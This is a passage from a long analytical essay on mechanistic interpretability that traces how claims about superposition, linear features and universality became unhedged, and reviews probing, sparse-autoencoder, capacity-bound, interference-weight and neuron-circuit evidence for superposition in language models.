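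Near the end of the paper, they wrote that they were "pretty persuaded" that features and superposition were a useful theory in practice, but that "it still isn't that tested". By then they also believed that many features were in "cross-layer superposition", spread over several layers at once. They expected attention heads to share features in the same way, and were increasingly concerned about superposition in the weights. These extensions all assume ordinary superposition, so researchers who worked on them had less reason to test it.

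### An obstacle and a hope

Research agendas also built on the conjectures. In May 2023, *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described what researchers might do once they had dealt with superposition, such as finding large-scale structure in networks comparable to the organs of a body. Olah warned that nearly everything in the essay was extremely speculative, but the warning covered what might come later, and the essay referred to superposition without qualification. Researchers had already found large-scale structure in image models, and Olah wrote that "the extensive superposition of language models" had made it harder to find there. The essay appeared eight months after *Toy Models of Superposition* and more than four months before *Towards Monosemanticity*.

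In the same essay, Olah hedged about universality but dropped the hedge within a single sentence. He expected universality to hold "to at least some extent", meaning that universal features probably exist, but then concluded that it was well worth finding "these universal features", which treated them as things waiting to be identified.

Once researchers saw superposition as the obstacle to their agenda, the natural question was how to overcome it. According to the explainer *what are polysemantic neurons*, Olah called superposition "now primarily an engineering problem" after *Towards Monosemanticity*. Calling it an engineering problem assumes that superposition exists without first establishing it. The explainer was more careful about the paper's result and wrote that the new units were "(claimed to)" be more interpretable.

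Researchers also began to hedge again. In January 2025, 29 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a long list of unsolved problems. They called sparse dictionary learning the field's most popular unsupervised method for decomposing a network, and wrote that nobody knew whether superposition, which "underpins" it, was "fundamentally valid or merely pragmatically useful". They also listed linearity among the method's assumptions and distinguished the weak form of linearity from the strong form.

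The meaning of linearity was less settled than its use suggested. In July 2024, Olah revisited the hypothesis in *What is a Linear Representation?* because new work on multidimensional features had shown that some of the Anthropic team's writing was "unclear". By then, researchers had already relied on the hypothesis to train SAEs with tens of millions of entries.

### What newcomers read

The most careful of the early teaching texts is Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022), which Nanda hoped would become a "canonical source". It presents both universality and the idea that features are directions as hypotheses, and Nanda considered the boldest version of universality "probably false". It also distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, and Nanda called it "extremely unclear" whether the geometry of the toy models carries over to real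 ones. But the glossary states without qualification that features are "the fundamental building block of models".

Nanda argued for superposition in the residual stream on the grounds that a model might have 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and only 768 dimensions in its stream, so there "almost has to be" more features than dimensions. This argument holds if every token counts as a feature with its own direction. But counting tokens only makes superposition plausible and doesn't measure it, because a network can distinguish many things by combining fewer features. For example, it can distinguish sixteen colored shapes using four neurons for shape and four for color.

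Nanda also distinguished superposition in the residual stream, which stores information and passes it on, from superposition in neurons, which compute with it. The argument about vocabulary size applies only to the residual stream. Shorter introductions tend to omit this distinction, so readers can easily mistake a good reason to expect superposition in the residual stream for a reason to expect it everywhere.

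Nanda followed the glossary with a series of posts called *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In the post on polysemanticity and superposition (2023), Nanda calls the idea that models compute features "our current best understanding" and asks readers to explore superposition. Nanda later added a note at the top recommending new work that trains SAEs "to take features out of superposition". Describing SAEs this way assumes that the features were in superposition to begin with.

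Two personal tutorials from May 2025 differ in how confidently they present superposition. *mechanistic interpretability part 2* (2025) says that superposition "offers a compelling explanation" for polysemantic neurons. *Superposition* (2025) states as fact that features can't line up with neurons "because there are more features", and that this "leads to polysemanticity".

An online textbook goes further, describing features as "The Atoms of Representation" in the title of its chapter on them. Olah and colleagues had compared features to cells, but as part of a claim they called speculative.

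### Introductions in 2026

The first lines of a research paper are a good place to look for default assumptions, because authors use them to say what they think nobody will dispute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) opens by saying that concepts "need not be aligned to individual neurons", citing Smolensky's work from 1986, and that research "has thus turned" to tools such as SAEs. The word "thus" implies that the first claim justifies the turn to SAEs, but that claim only gives researchers a reason to check whether concepts match neurons. They have a reason to replace neurons with a learned dictionary only if concepts mostly don't match neurons and do match sparse directions. Arora, Wu and colleagues went on to report that neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE entries.

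In August 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* with the unhedged statement that "models leverage superposition in maximizing their capacity". A few sentences later, they write that others have "postulated" that superposition in the weights causes interference. They treat this newer claim about interference with the caution that researchers once applied to the claim that models use superposition.

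*Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on November 17, 2026, defines "neuronal superposition" as what happens when a neuron "activates on many unrelated concepts". That is the usual definition of polysemanticity, the observation that superposition was proposed to explain. Under this definition, superposition can't be wrong, because anyone who finds a neuron that responds to cats and cars has found it, whether or not the layer has more features than dimensions. One post is weak evidence about the field, but Lawrence Chan had already tried to clear up the same confusion in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

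In the same autumn, several researchers again treated superposition as a claim open to dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, who had co-written *Zoom In*, used the past tense to say that superposition "was" the leading explanation for polysemanticity, and argued that the field had misread the evidence. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, listed the observations that had led researchers away from neurons and wrote that, "taken at face value", these suggest that superposition makes neurons uninterpretable. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, divided the claim much as Nanda had, and expected something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. These writers were all disputing at least part of the default view, so they had a reason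 to spell it out that other writers lacked.

| Text | Year | Claim | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | 2022 | Toy results carry over to real networks | "very unclear" |
| Nanda's glossary | 2022 | Features are directions | "the hypothesis" |
| Nanda's glossary | 2022 | Universality, in its boldest form | "probably false" |
| Nanda's open problems | 2023 | Models compute features | "our current best understanding" |
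| Olah | 2023 | Language models have superposition | "the extensive superposition of language models" |
| Olah | 2023 | Universality | "to at least some extent" |
| Bricken and colleagues | 2023 | Superposition explains polysemantic neurons | "one potential cause" |
| Bricken and colleagues | 2023 | The layer has more features than neurons | "because we believe" |
| Templeton and colleagues, introduction | 2024 | Linearity and superposition | "If one believes these hypotheses" |
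| Templeton and colleagues, limitations | 2024 | Features and superposition | "it still isn't that tested" |
| Sharkey and colleagues | 2025 | Superposition | "fundamentally valid or merely pragmatically useful" |
| *mechanistic interpretability part 2* | 2025 | Superposition explains polysemantic neurons | "offers a compelling explanation" |
| *Superposition* | 2025 | Superposition explains polysemantic neurons | "leads to polysemanticity" |
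| Arora, Wu and colleagues | 2026 | Concepts don't match neurons | "need not be aligned" |
| *Characterizing interference weights* | 2026 | Models have superposition | "models leverage superposition" |
| Cammarata | 2026 | Superposition explains polysemantic neurons | "the leading explanation" (in the past) |
| nuppal | 2026 | Definition of superposition | "activates on many unrelated concepts" |
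| Shone and Dunlap | 2026 | Superposition makes neurons uninterpretable | "taken at face value" |
| *Features* | undated | Features are the basic units | "The Atoms of Representation" |

The table shows that these wordings were in use, but not how common each was. It also does not show a steady loss of caution, since Olah was firmer in 2023 than Sharkey and colleagues were in 2025. Whether writers hedge seems to depend more on the purpose of the sentence than on its date. They hedge claims about superposition when it is their subject, as in a list of limitations or a glossary entry, and tend to drop the hedge when they use superposition to explain why neurons are confusing or why language models are hard to study.

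Writers stopped hedging most visibly when they described superposition. They stated linearity less often, because the equation for an SAE already contains it. They mostly kept hedging claims about universality, which they never stated as firmly as the other two.

### A method that comes with its assumptions

A researcher can train an SAE without taking a position on these assumptions, because they are built into the method. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, note that SAEs rely on linearity and on features being naturally sparse. The usual choice of an oversized dictionary adds the assumption of superposition. The method then produces a list of "features", which the researcher writes about.

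Released SAEs shorten the process further. Training SAEs on a large model is expensive, so groups began to share them. Templeton and colleagues noted in May 2024 that open-source SAEs existed for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that researchers often use for experiments. Later that year, the research group EleutherAI released a set for every layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection for its own Gemma 2 models. Researchers can train and load SAEs with the software library SAELens and browse their dictionary entries on the website Neuronpedia.

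In November 2025, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues presented *circuit-tracer*, a library for finding circuits made of such features, because the tools for doing so had been "spread across multiple libraries". Three of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

These tools make research less work and easier to repeat, which is a good reason to use them. Using them also fixes the units of analysis before a project starts. A student who downloads a dictionary of features can ask which ones a model uses to answer a question, but would have to work without it to ask whether the model has features of this kind at all.

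### Forums, training programs and a small group

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared in public in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image model's output. The distinction was real in computer vision, but Olah's group turned to language models in 2021. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying the internals of language models since at least 2016 and had held their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018.

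The two communities hardly read each other's work. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, mechanistic researchers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops until mid-2023. Some argued against publishing because they feared their findings would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers didn't know the community existed. When mechanistic researchers started submitting papers to academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing known methods. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also describes this clash.

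Some of the earlier work that the newcomers had missed bore on their assumptions. NLP researchers had already argued about whether anyone could understand a large model as the sum of its individual neurons, and they had applied sparse coding to word representations since at least 2018. They had also learned to distrust probes, after some probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. That finding matters for linearity because a successful linear probe is one of the main reasons for thinking that a model represents a concept as a direction.

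New researchers were unlikely to come across these debates. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that popular guides often begin the literature in 2021 or 2022, around the time of *Toy Models of Superposition*. Many people entered the field from outside machine learning through the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), which has run since 2021. The training course ARENA has exercises on superposition and SAEs. Templeton and colleagues sent readers who wanted a general introduction to Nanda's guide and reading list. Nanda described one talk as "in part an ad" for the 200 problems, and a shared online table showed who was working on each.

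The central papers came from a small group of researchers. Tristan Hume, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity*. *Scaling Monosemanticity* has 26 authors, 12 of whom had also worked on *Towards Monosemanticity*. A further co-author, Hoagy Cunningham, had led a separate project that found interpretable features with SAEs at about the same time as *Towards Monosemanticity*. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that work from Anthropic often becomes a focus for the whole community, and cite the many SAE papers that followed *Towards Monosemanticity*.

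Money and jobs drew other researchers in. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, had granted millions of dollars for this kind of work. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how NLP researchers started calling their own work mechanistic, partly because students and funders were looking for it. Barez and colleagues also describe scattered communities coming together under the term. Adopting the label did not commit researchers to superposition, but it brought more of them into a community where SAEs were the main tool.

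### Did the tools harden the wording, or did the evidence?

These texts show the order of some events, but not that tools, courses or forums made writers drop their hedges. Templeton and colleagues, who used SAEs, wrote that the toy models and the difficulty of interpreting polysemantic neurons set off the efforts to apply dictionary learning. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who want researchers to return to neurons, similarly say in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that the view of neurons as too polysemantic to study directly led much of the field to learned features. People on both sides of the dispute agree that the belief came before the method.

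It is a plausible inference that the method then strengthened the belief, since people who work with SAEs every day also read and write about features in superposition every day. But writers may have become more confident because SAEs worked, which is a better reason. A researcher who has seen a model write insecure code after a change to one dictionary entry has some evidence, and might reasonably stop writing "hypothesized".

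If results had been the main cause, the wording should have become firmer after they came in, but the dates only partly fit this. The unhedged tutorial of 2025 and the Anthropic introduction of 2026 came after *Scaling Monosemanticity*. However, Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* mentioned "the extensive superposition of language models" before Anthropic had published any SAE results, although it is an informal note and his team may have had unpublished results by then. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also had the most impressive results, yet it described the theory as not well tested.

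## Has superposition been shown in trained networks?

The evidence for superposition is fairly good in the residual stream of language models and much weaker in their MLP neurons. Since nobody can yet count a large model's features, this evidence is indirect, and most of it fits at least one other explanation.

### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Superposition explains polysemantic neurons by a shortage of space. But Lecomte and colleagues (2024) argued in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can also become polysemantic in a network with plenty of space. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) summarizes their result as showing that random starting weights can place a neuron near several concepts at once.

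Features can plausibly come to share neurons by chance, even when a network has neurons to spare. Suppose that each of 100 features comes to be represented by whichever of 1,000 neurons happens to match it best at the start of training. The features form 4,950 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs will share one even though some 900 neurons remain unused.

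With 10,000 neurons, the expected number of pairs of features that share a neuron falls to about 0.5. So if each neuron represents fewer features as networks grow, that doesn't tell us whether features shared neurons from lack of space or by accident. The two explanations predict different results in networks with more neurons than features, where superposition is unnecessary but features can still share neurons by accident. Testing this in a real network again requires a count of its features.

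Some neurons may only look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that activate a neuron may share a word but not a meaning. A neuron that responds to "tie" in texts about clothes and in texts about football seems to detect two different things if researchers sort its inputs by meaning, but it may just detect the word. Cammarata proposes that neurons grow from one concept into neighboring ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

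| Explanation | More features than dimensions? | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Yes | Separately readable features outnumber dimensions, and their overlap causes errors |
| Rotated features | No | A rotation gives every feature its own dimension |
| Accident of training | Not necessarily | Neurons share features even when there are neurons to spare |
| Shared word | No | The neuron responds to one spelling in all its senses |
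| Growth from one concept | Not necessarily | Checkpoints from training show each new meaning developing from an old one |

These explanations can all be true of different neurons in the same network. Shi and colleagues suggest a further measure, the benefit of superposition, which compares how well a layer's features can be recovered to the best recovery possible with non-overlapping directions at the same width. Researchers can calculate this in a toy model because they chose the features, but in a language model they have to estimate the features first, and their method may rely on an assumption about whether the layer uses superposition.

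### Sparse probing

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues made an early attempt to find superposition in real language models. They chose the features themselves instead of using learned dictionaries. Their more than 100 features fell into ten categories, including the programming language of a source file, the part of speech of a word, and the occupation of a named person. They looked for these features in the MLP neurons of seven models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

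For each feature, they collected the neurons' activations on labeled text and trained linear classifiers that could use at most *k* neurons. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases found). If a classifier with one neuron scores about as well as one with many, the feature may have a neuron of its own. If the score keeps rising as *k* grows, the feature is spread over several neurons.

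In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed dedicated to broad contexts, such as Python code. In the early layers, single neurons responded to many unrelated word sequences, and combinations of these neurons represented features such as the compound "social security". They interpreted this as superposition "in the wild", reasoning that a language has far more word sequences than a layer has neurons, so the layer has to use the same neurons for many sequences.

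The experiment shows that early layers don't give each of these features its own neuron, but not that the layers hold more features than neurons. Even the smallest of these models has 2,048 neurons in each MLP block, far more than the features the researchers looked for. Features that are rotated relative to the neurons would also be spread over several neurons, even without superposition. Gurnee and colleagues defined polysemanticity as "a consequence of *superposition*", so they had no category for polysemantic neurons with another cause.

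Gurnee and colleagues' second line of evidence came from the weights. In toy models, neurons that handle features in superposition tend to have large weights and negative biases, because a negative bias suppresses small amounts of interference from other features. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern most strongly in the first quarter of the MLP layers. This is better evidence than their first, since it tests a prediction of the theory. But a neuron that detects "social" followed by "security" computes an AND, which needs a negative bias even when no features overlap. Early layers may show the pattern because they detect many short word sequences.

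Gurnee and colleagues also cautioned that the neurons that seemed dedicated to one feature might not be. For example, a probe for politicians may pick out a neuron that responds to politics in general if the comparison texts contain no other political content. They wrote that conclusive statements about whether a neuron has only one meaning "remain methodologically out of reach".

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

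SAEs seemed to make features countable, and those trained on large models had millions of active dictionary entries. Researchers can check whether such entries reflect what a model has learned by training the same kind of SAE on an untrained network.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

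| Version | Weights | Vectors for the input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomized, embeddings kept | Random, with the learned weights' mean and variance | Learned |
| Fully randomized | Random, with the learned weights' mean and variance | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Before training | Original starting weights | Original starting vectors |
| Control | Learned | A new random vector each time a token appears |

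The researchers trained the SAEs on the residual stream over 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE's dictionary had 64 times as many entries as the stream had dimensions, and 32 entries were active at a time. They sampled 100 entries from each SAE and had a language model write a short explanation of when each was active. The language model was then given texts with certain tokens marked and judged, from the explanation alone, whether the entry was active on those tokens.

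In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The SAEs also rebuilt the activations of trained and randomized networks about equally well. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored noticeably lower on interpretability. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who could use such scores to tell trained one-layer models from random ones.

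The control suggests that the structure comes from the tokens' fixed vectors. In a fully randomized transformer, each token still has the same vector every time it appears. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and the residual stream of the smallest model in the study has 512 dimensions, so even the untrained model has far more token directions than dimensions. An SAE can find some of these directions, and a language model can easily explain an entry that is active on a single word. The control removes this structure by giving each token a new vector every time it appears.

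Random layers can also pass the structure on. Suppose that an input is a sum of feature directions, $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of strengths. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives

$Wx = (WD)z$

The multiplication changes only the features' directions, not their strengths, so an SAE may recover them as well afterward as before. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks with a nonlinearity may add sparse structure. After they passed standard word embeddings through a random two-layer network, SAEs could describe the results more sparsely than the original embeddings. They left open whether preserving or adding sparse structure matters more in transformers. They also cited a chess experiment in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. One reason may be that useful chess concepts, such as a fork, need not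 be rare in the data the way most words are.

So neither a high average interpretability score nor accurate reconstruction is good evidence that a network has learned features in superposition. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. The problem extends to measures built on SAEs. For example, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* estimates the number of "effective features" in a network from the entropy of its SAE activations, and this estimate is informative only if those activations correspond to features of the network.

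Some of the evidence from SAEs still holds. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each entry responded to. In trained models, this number grew in later layers, as one would expect if the entries became more abstract, but in randomized models it stayed low. The evidence from steering also holds, since a random network has no sensible behavior to steer. Researchers made Claude 3 Sonnet write insecure code by raising one entry, which showed that the entry's direction affected a trained model's behavior. But steering shows this for only one direction at a time, so it doesn't establish superposition, which is a claim about the number of directions.

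### How many features could a layer hold?

Whether a layer could hold that many features is a mathematical question, and researchers answered much of it in 2026. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separated two claims that discussions of linearity often merge. One is that the layer's state is a sum of feature directions, $h = Az$, where the columns $a_i$ of $A$ are the directions and $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The other is that a linear probe $b_i$ can read each feature back:

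$|b_i \cdot h - z_i| < \epsilon$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest error we accept. The condition must hold for every feature and every input on which at most $k$ of the $m$ features are active.

The simplest method uses each feature's own direction as its probe. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so with 4,096 dimensions a typical stray reading is about 1/64, or 0.016. If 20 other features are active at full strength, their stray readings usually cancel in part and add up to about 0.07. In the worst case they all have the same sign and add up to 0.31. Keeping the worst case, roughly $k/\sqrt{d}$, below $\epsilon$ takes a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2$. It also takes a factor of $\log m$, because some pairs among a great many directions overlap more than is typical. Garg and colleagues therefore get an upper bound on the dimensions needed:

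$d = O_\epsilon(k^2 \log m)$

The harder part was to prove that no other arrangement does much better, because feature directions don't have to be nearly at right angles. If "cat" is $(1, 0)$ and "happy" is $(0.71, 0.71)$, they are only 45 degrees apart, yet the probe $(1, -1)$ reads "cat" perfectly because its overlap with "happy" is zero. A probe's accuracy depends on how much it overlaps with the directions of other features.

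Garg and colleagues put all these overlaps in a table with $m$ rows and $m$ columns. Its diagonal entries have to be close to 1, and its rank, the number of independent rows, can't exceed $d$. A known theorem implies that if $d$ is too small, any large group of features contains a pair with a substantial overlap. Counting such pairs then shows that at least one probe must overlap substantially with $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign, so an input that activates those $k$ features gives a reading with too large an error. The resulting lower bound is close to the upper one:

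$d = \Omega_\epsilon\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log \frac{m}{k}\right)$

Reading the features with a nonlinear method needs far fewer dimensions. Classical results on compressed sensing give $k \log(m/k)$, but that method searches for the sparsest list of feature strengths that fits the state, which takes far more computation than a single linear step.

The figures below use natural logarithms and leave out the constants in all three formulas. Those constants depend on the accepted error and may be large, so the figures are useful for comparison but are not actual requirements.

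| Features (*m*) | Active at once (*k*) | Enough for linear reading | Lower bound for linear reading | Enough for nonlinear reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 | 5,500 | 1,400 | 220 |
| 1 billion | 20 | 8,300 | 2,400 | 350 |
| 1 million | 40 | 22,000 | 4,400 | 410 |

The number of dimensions a model needs depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many it has in total. A thousand times as many features takes only 1.5 times as many dimensions, but twice as many active features takes four times as many. Garg and colleagues also show that giving the probe a bias and an activation function, which makes it equivalent to a neuron in the next layer, doesn't help much in classifying whether each feature is present.

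The theorem shows that superposition is possible on a very large scale, but not that any trained network uses it. It also doesn't validate the dictionaries that researchers have trained. The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had almost 12 million entries that became active at least once, with just under 300 active at a time on average. With $m$ = 12 million and $k$ = 300, the formula for linear reading gives about 1.5 million dimensions, whereas language models have thousands. Thousands may still be enough, because the model doesn't need to read every combination correctly and typical interference is much smaller than the worst case. Alternatively, many of the entries may not be separate features.

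The same arithmetic underlies a proposed link between superposition and scaling laws, the regular fall in a language model's loss as the model grows. Shi and colleagues list these laws among the phenomena that superposition might explain, citing Liu and colleagues (2025). If two random directions overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, the squared error from each overlap is about $1/d$, and doubling the width $d$ halves it. Loss that comes mainly from interference should then fall in the same way. But loss would also fall with width if a model gave each feature its own dimension and dropped the features that didn't fit, because a wider model would drop fewer. How fast it fell would depend on how common the dropped features were. A smooth scaling curve is therefore consistent with superposition but weak evidence for it.

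### Weights that make predictions worse

Interference hurts a network's performance, and a network with enough room for its features could avoid it. Evidence of interference in a trained network would therefore help to distinguish superposition from competing explanations. Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson looked for such evidence in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published by Anthropic in August 2026.

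Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. The simplest path through the model skips attention and the MLP block. The current token adds its vector to the stream, and the output layer takes the dot product of the stream with a vector for each possible next token. One token's direct effect on another's score is thus the dot product of these two vectors, which Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight. This path has about 16.8 million virtual weights, but they all come from about 2.1 million parameters, so training can't set each one separately.

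To complete ACETYLCHOLINE, the model should predict a final "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" instead raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. Turner and colleagues argue that nothing would have pushed this weight to be large if training could have set it directly.

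This usually causes no problem because other paths lower the score of "utions". To measure how common such weights are, the researchers estimated how much each virtual weight changed the model's output (its effectiveness) and whether removing it raised or lowered the loss (its helpfulness). To include the MLP block, they replaced its neurons with 4,096 learned features from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts a block's output from its input. This gave about 331 million virtual weights.

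| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights | Loss rises by about 0.01 |
| Removing the least effective 85% | Loss rises by about 0.07 |
| Share of 7,765 sampled weights that help on average | 47.6% |
| The most effective weights | Nearly all helpful, with at least ten times the effect of any harmful one |

For comparison, the model's training loss ended at about 3.33. Harmful weights therefore existed, but most did little harm, as expected if training removes the interference that matters and leaves the rest. The size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to whether it helped.

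The "utions" example is some of the most direct evidence for superposition in a trained language model. It involves only tokens, which researchers can count, so it doesn't depend on an SAE or transcoder having found the right features. It also comes from text, whereas earlier demonstrations of interference used artificial data.

There are two reasons for caution. The loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights. More importantly, the argument treats each token as a feature. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the model may instead break tokens down into properties such as language or part of speech. If it represents 4,096 tokens with fewer than 256 properties, "IN" might raise the score of "utions" because "utions" often follows other tokens that share a property with "IN". That would be overgeneralization, which doesn't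 require more features than dimensions.

### The residual stream and the neurons

The interference study and most of the SAE results concern the residual stream, while the original puzzle was about neurons. An activation function acts on each neuron separately, so it makes sense to ask what a single neuron represents. The residual stream has no such function, so in principle one could rotate all its coordinates and adjust the weights that read and write them without changing the model's behavior. It is therefore unsurprising if a single coordinate of the stream responds to several things. Superposition in the stream depends only on how many feature directions it carries.

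In November 2026, Linsefors gave reasons for expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models at or near full capacity. Linsefors wouldn't expect any superposition in a model with spare capacity, because nothing has to be compressed.

One of Linsefors's reasons is that the stream has a much greater need for compression. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, for example, has 32 layers, each with 16,384 neurons, and they all write to the same 4,096-dimensional stream. That makes 524,288 neurons, or 128 for every dimension. If even a small fraction of them write separate pieces of information that later layers use, the stream has to carry more features than it has dimensions. This is not a proof, because neurons may repeat one another or overwrite what earlier layers wrote, but the argument would still hold if many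 of them did. A single MLP block, by contrast, has only four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Linsefors also expects that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Storing features is different from computing with them. A stored feature only has to be readable when a later layer needs it, but a neuron that computes with noisy inputs passes its errors on to everything that uses its output. Shi and colleagues describe a theoretical result by Adler and Shavit (2024) that gives this distinction some support. For families of simple yes-or-no tasks, a network that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers.

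Experiments on computation in superposition have had mixed results. Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value network showed that it is possible, at least when features are very rare. A later toy model appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, and its loss was lower than it could have achieved by computing 50 of them and ignoring the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces this advantage to an unintended mixture of the inputs in the target outputs, which the model learned to use. The advantage grew with the size of the mixture and vanished without it.

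Linsefors's remaining reason to doubt superposition in neurons comes from trained language models. A method called VPD, which splits a network's weights into simple components, found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there were neurons. If the neurons computed more functions than there are neurons, we would expect more components. This is evidence against superposition in neurons only to the extent that VPD finds all the components. Related methods reward explanations in which few components are active on any given input, which could lead them to merge separate computations.

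The main evidence for superposition is still Gurnee and colleagues' work on early layers, which is open to the objections about rotation and about neurons that compute an AND. More recently, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

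## What did researchers find when they went back to individual neurons?

Two studies from 2023 suggested that most individual neurons in language models are hard to interpret. At OpenAI, a team that included Nick Cammarata had GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and then predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. Cammarata later summarized the result as about 1.7% of the neurons being interpretable by the team's most generous measure. At Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues scored neurons from a one-layer model on a rubric with a maximum of 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The researchers wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

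Low scores like these could mean that the neurons have no clear meaning or that the methods of explaining them are poor. In 2026, researchers at Transluce, Goodfire and Anthropic went back to neurons with newer models and better tools, and concluded that the methods had been much of the problem.

### Circuits made of neurons

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues at the research lab Transluce and Stanford University asked how many neurons it takes to account for one behavior, and whether fewer SAE entries would be enough. They mainly tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun, "managers", is plural.

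They measured this preference, $m$, as the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on it, kept the top few as the circuit, and set all the others to their average activation. They then calculated how much of the preference survived:

$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$

Here $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron set to its average. If the preferences of $M$, $C$ and $\varnothing$ are 4, 3.8 and 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, ablating only the circuit to see whether the preference disappeared. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests.

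Neurons had looked worse in earlier work partly because researchers had compared SAE entries with the outputs of MLP blocks rather than with neuron activations. In this model, a matrix mixes the activations of each block's 14,336 neurons into the 4,096 numbers that the block adds to the residual stream. When Arora, Wu and colleagues used the neuron activations instead of those outputs, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

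A smaller gap remained because of how units were ranked. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a unit's effect by averaging slopes at several points between two inputs, and it is noisy in deep models. The researchers replaced it with RelP, which makes one backward pass through a version of the model whose nonlinear steps are replaced by linear ones. With RelP, neurons were as sparse as SAE entries. The final tests still used the original model, and experiments on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

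This counts somewhat against superposition in the neurons. If each feature were spread thinly over many neurons, a circuit should need far more neurons than SAE entries. But a small circuit can also consist of polysemantic neurons, because a task that only tests the choice between "does" and "do" won't reveal a neuron's other meanings. Arora, Wu and colleagues also studied a task with more steps, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from the city to the state, and steering those neurons could change the answer.

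### Rereading the two founding examples

In October 2026, Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that he and his co-authors had misread both examples that introduced superposition in *Zoom In*. He called his own view a working hypothesis.

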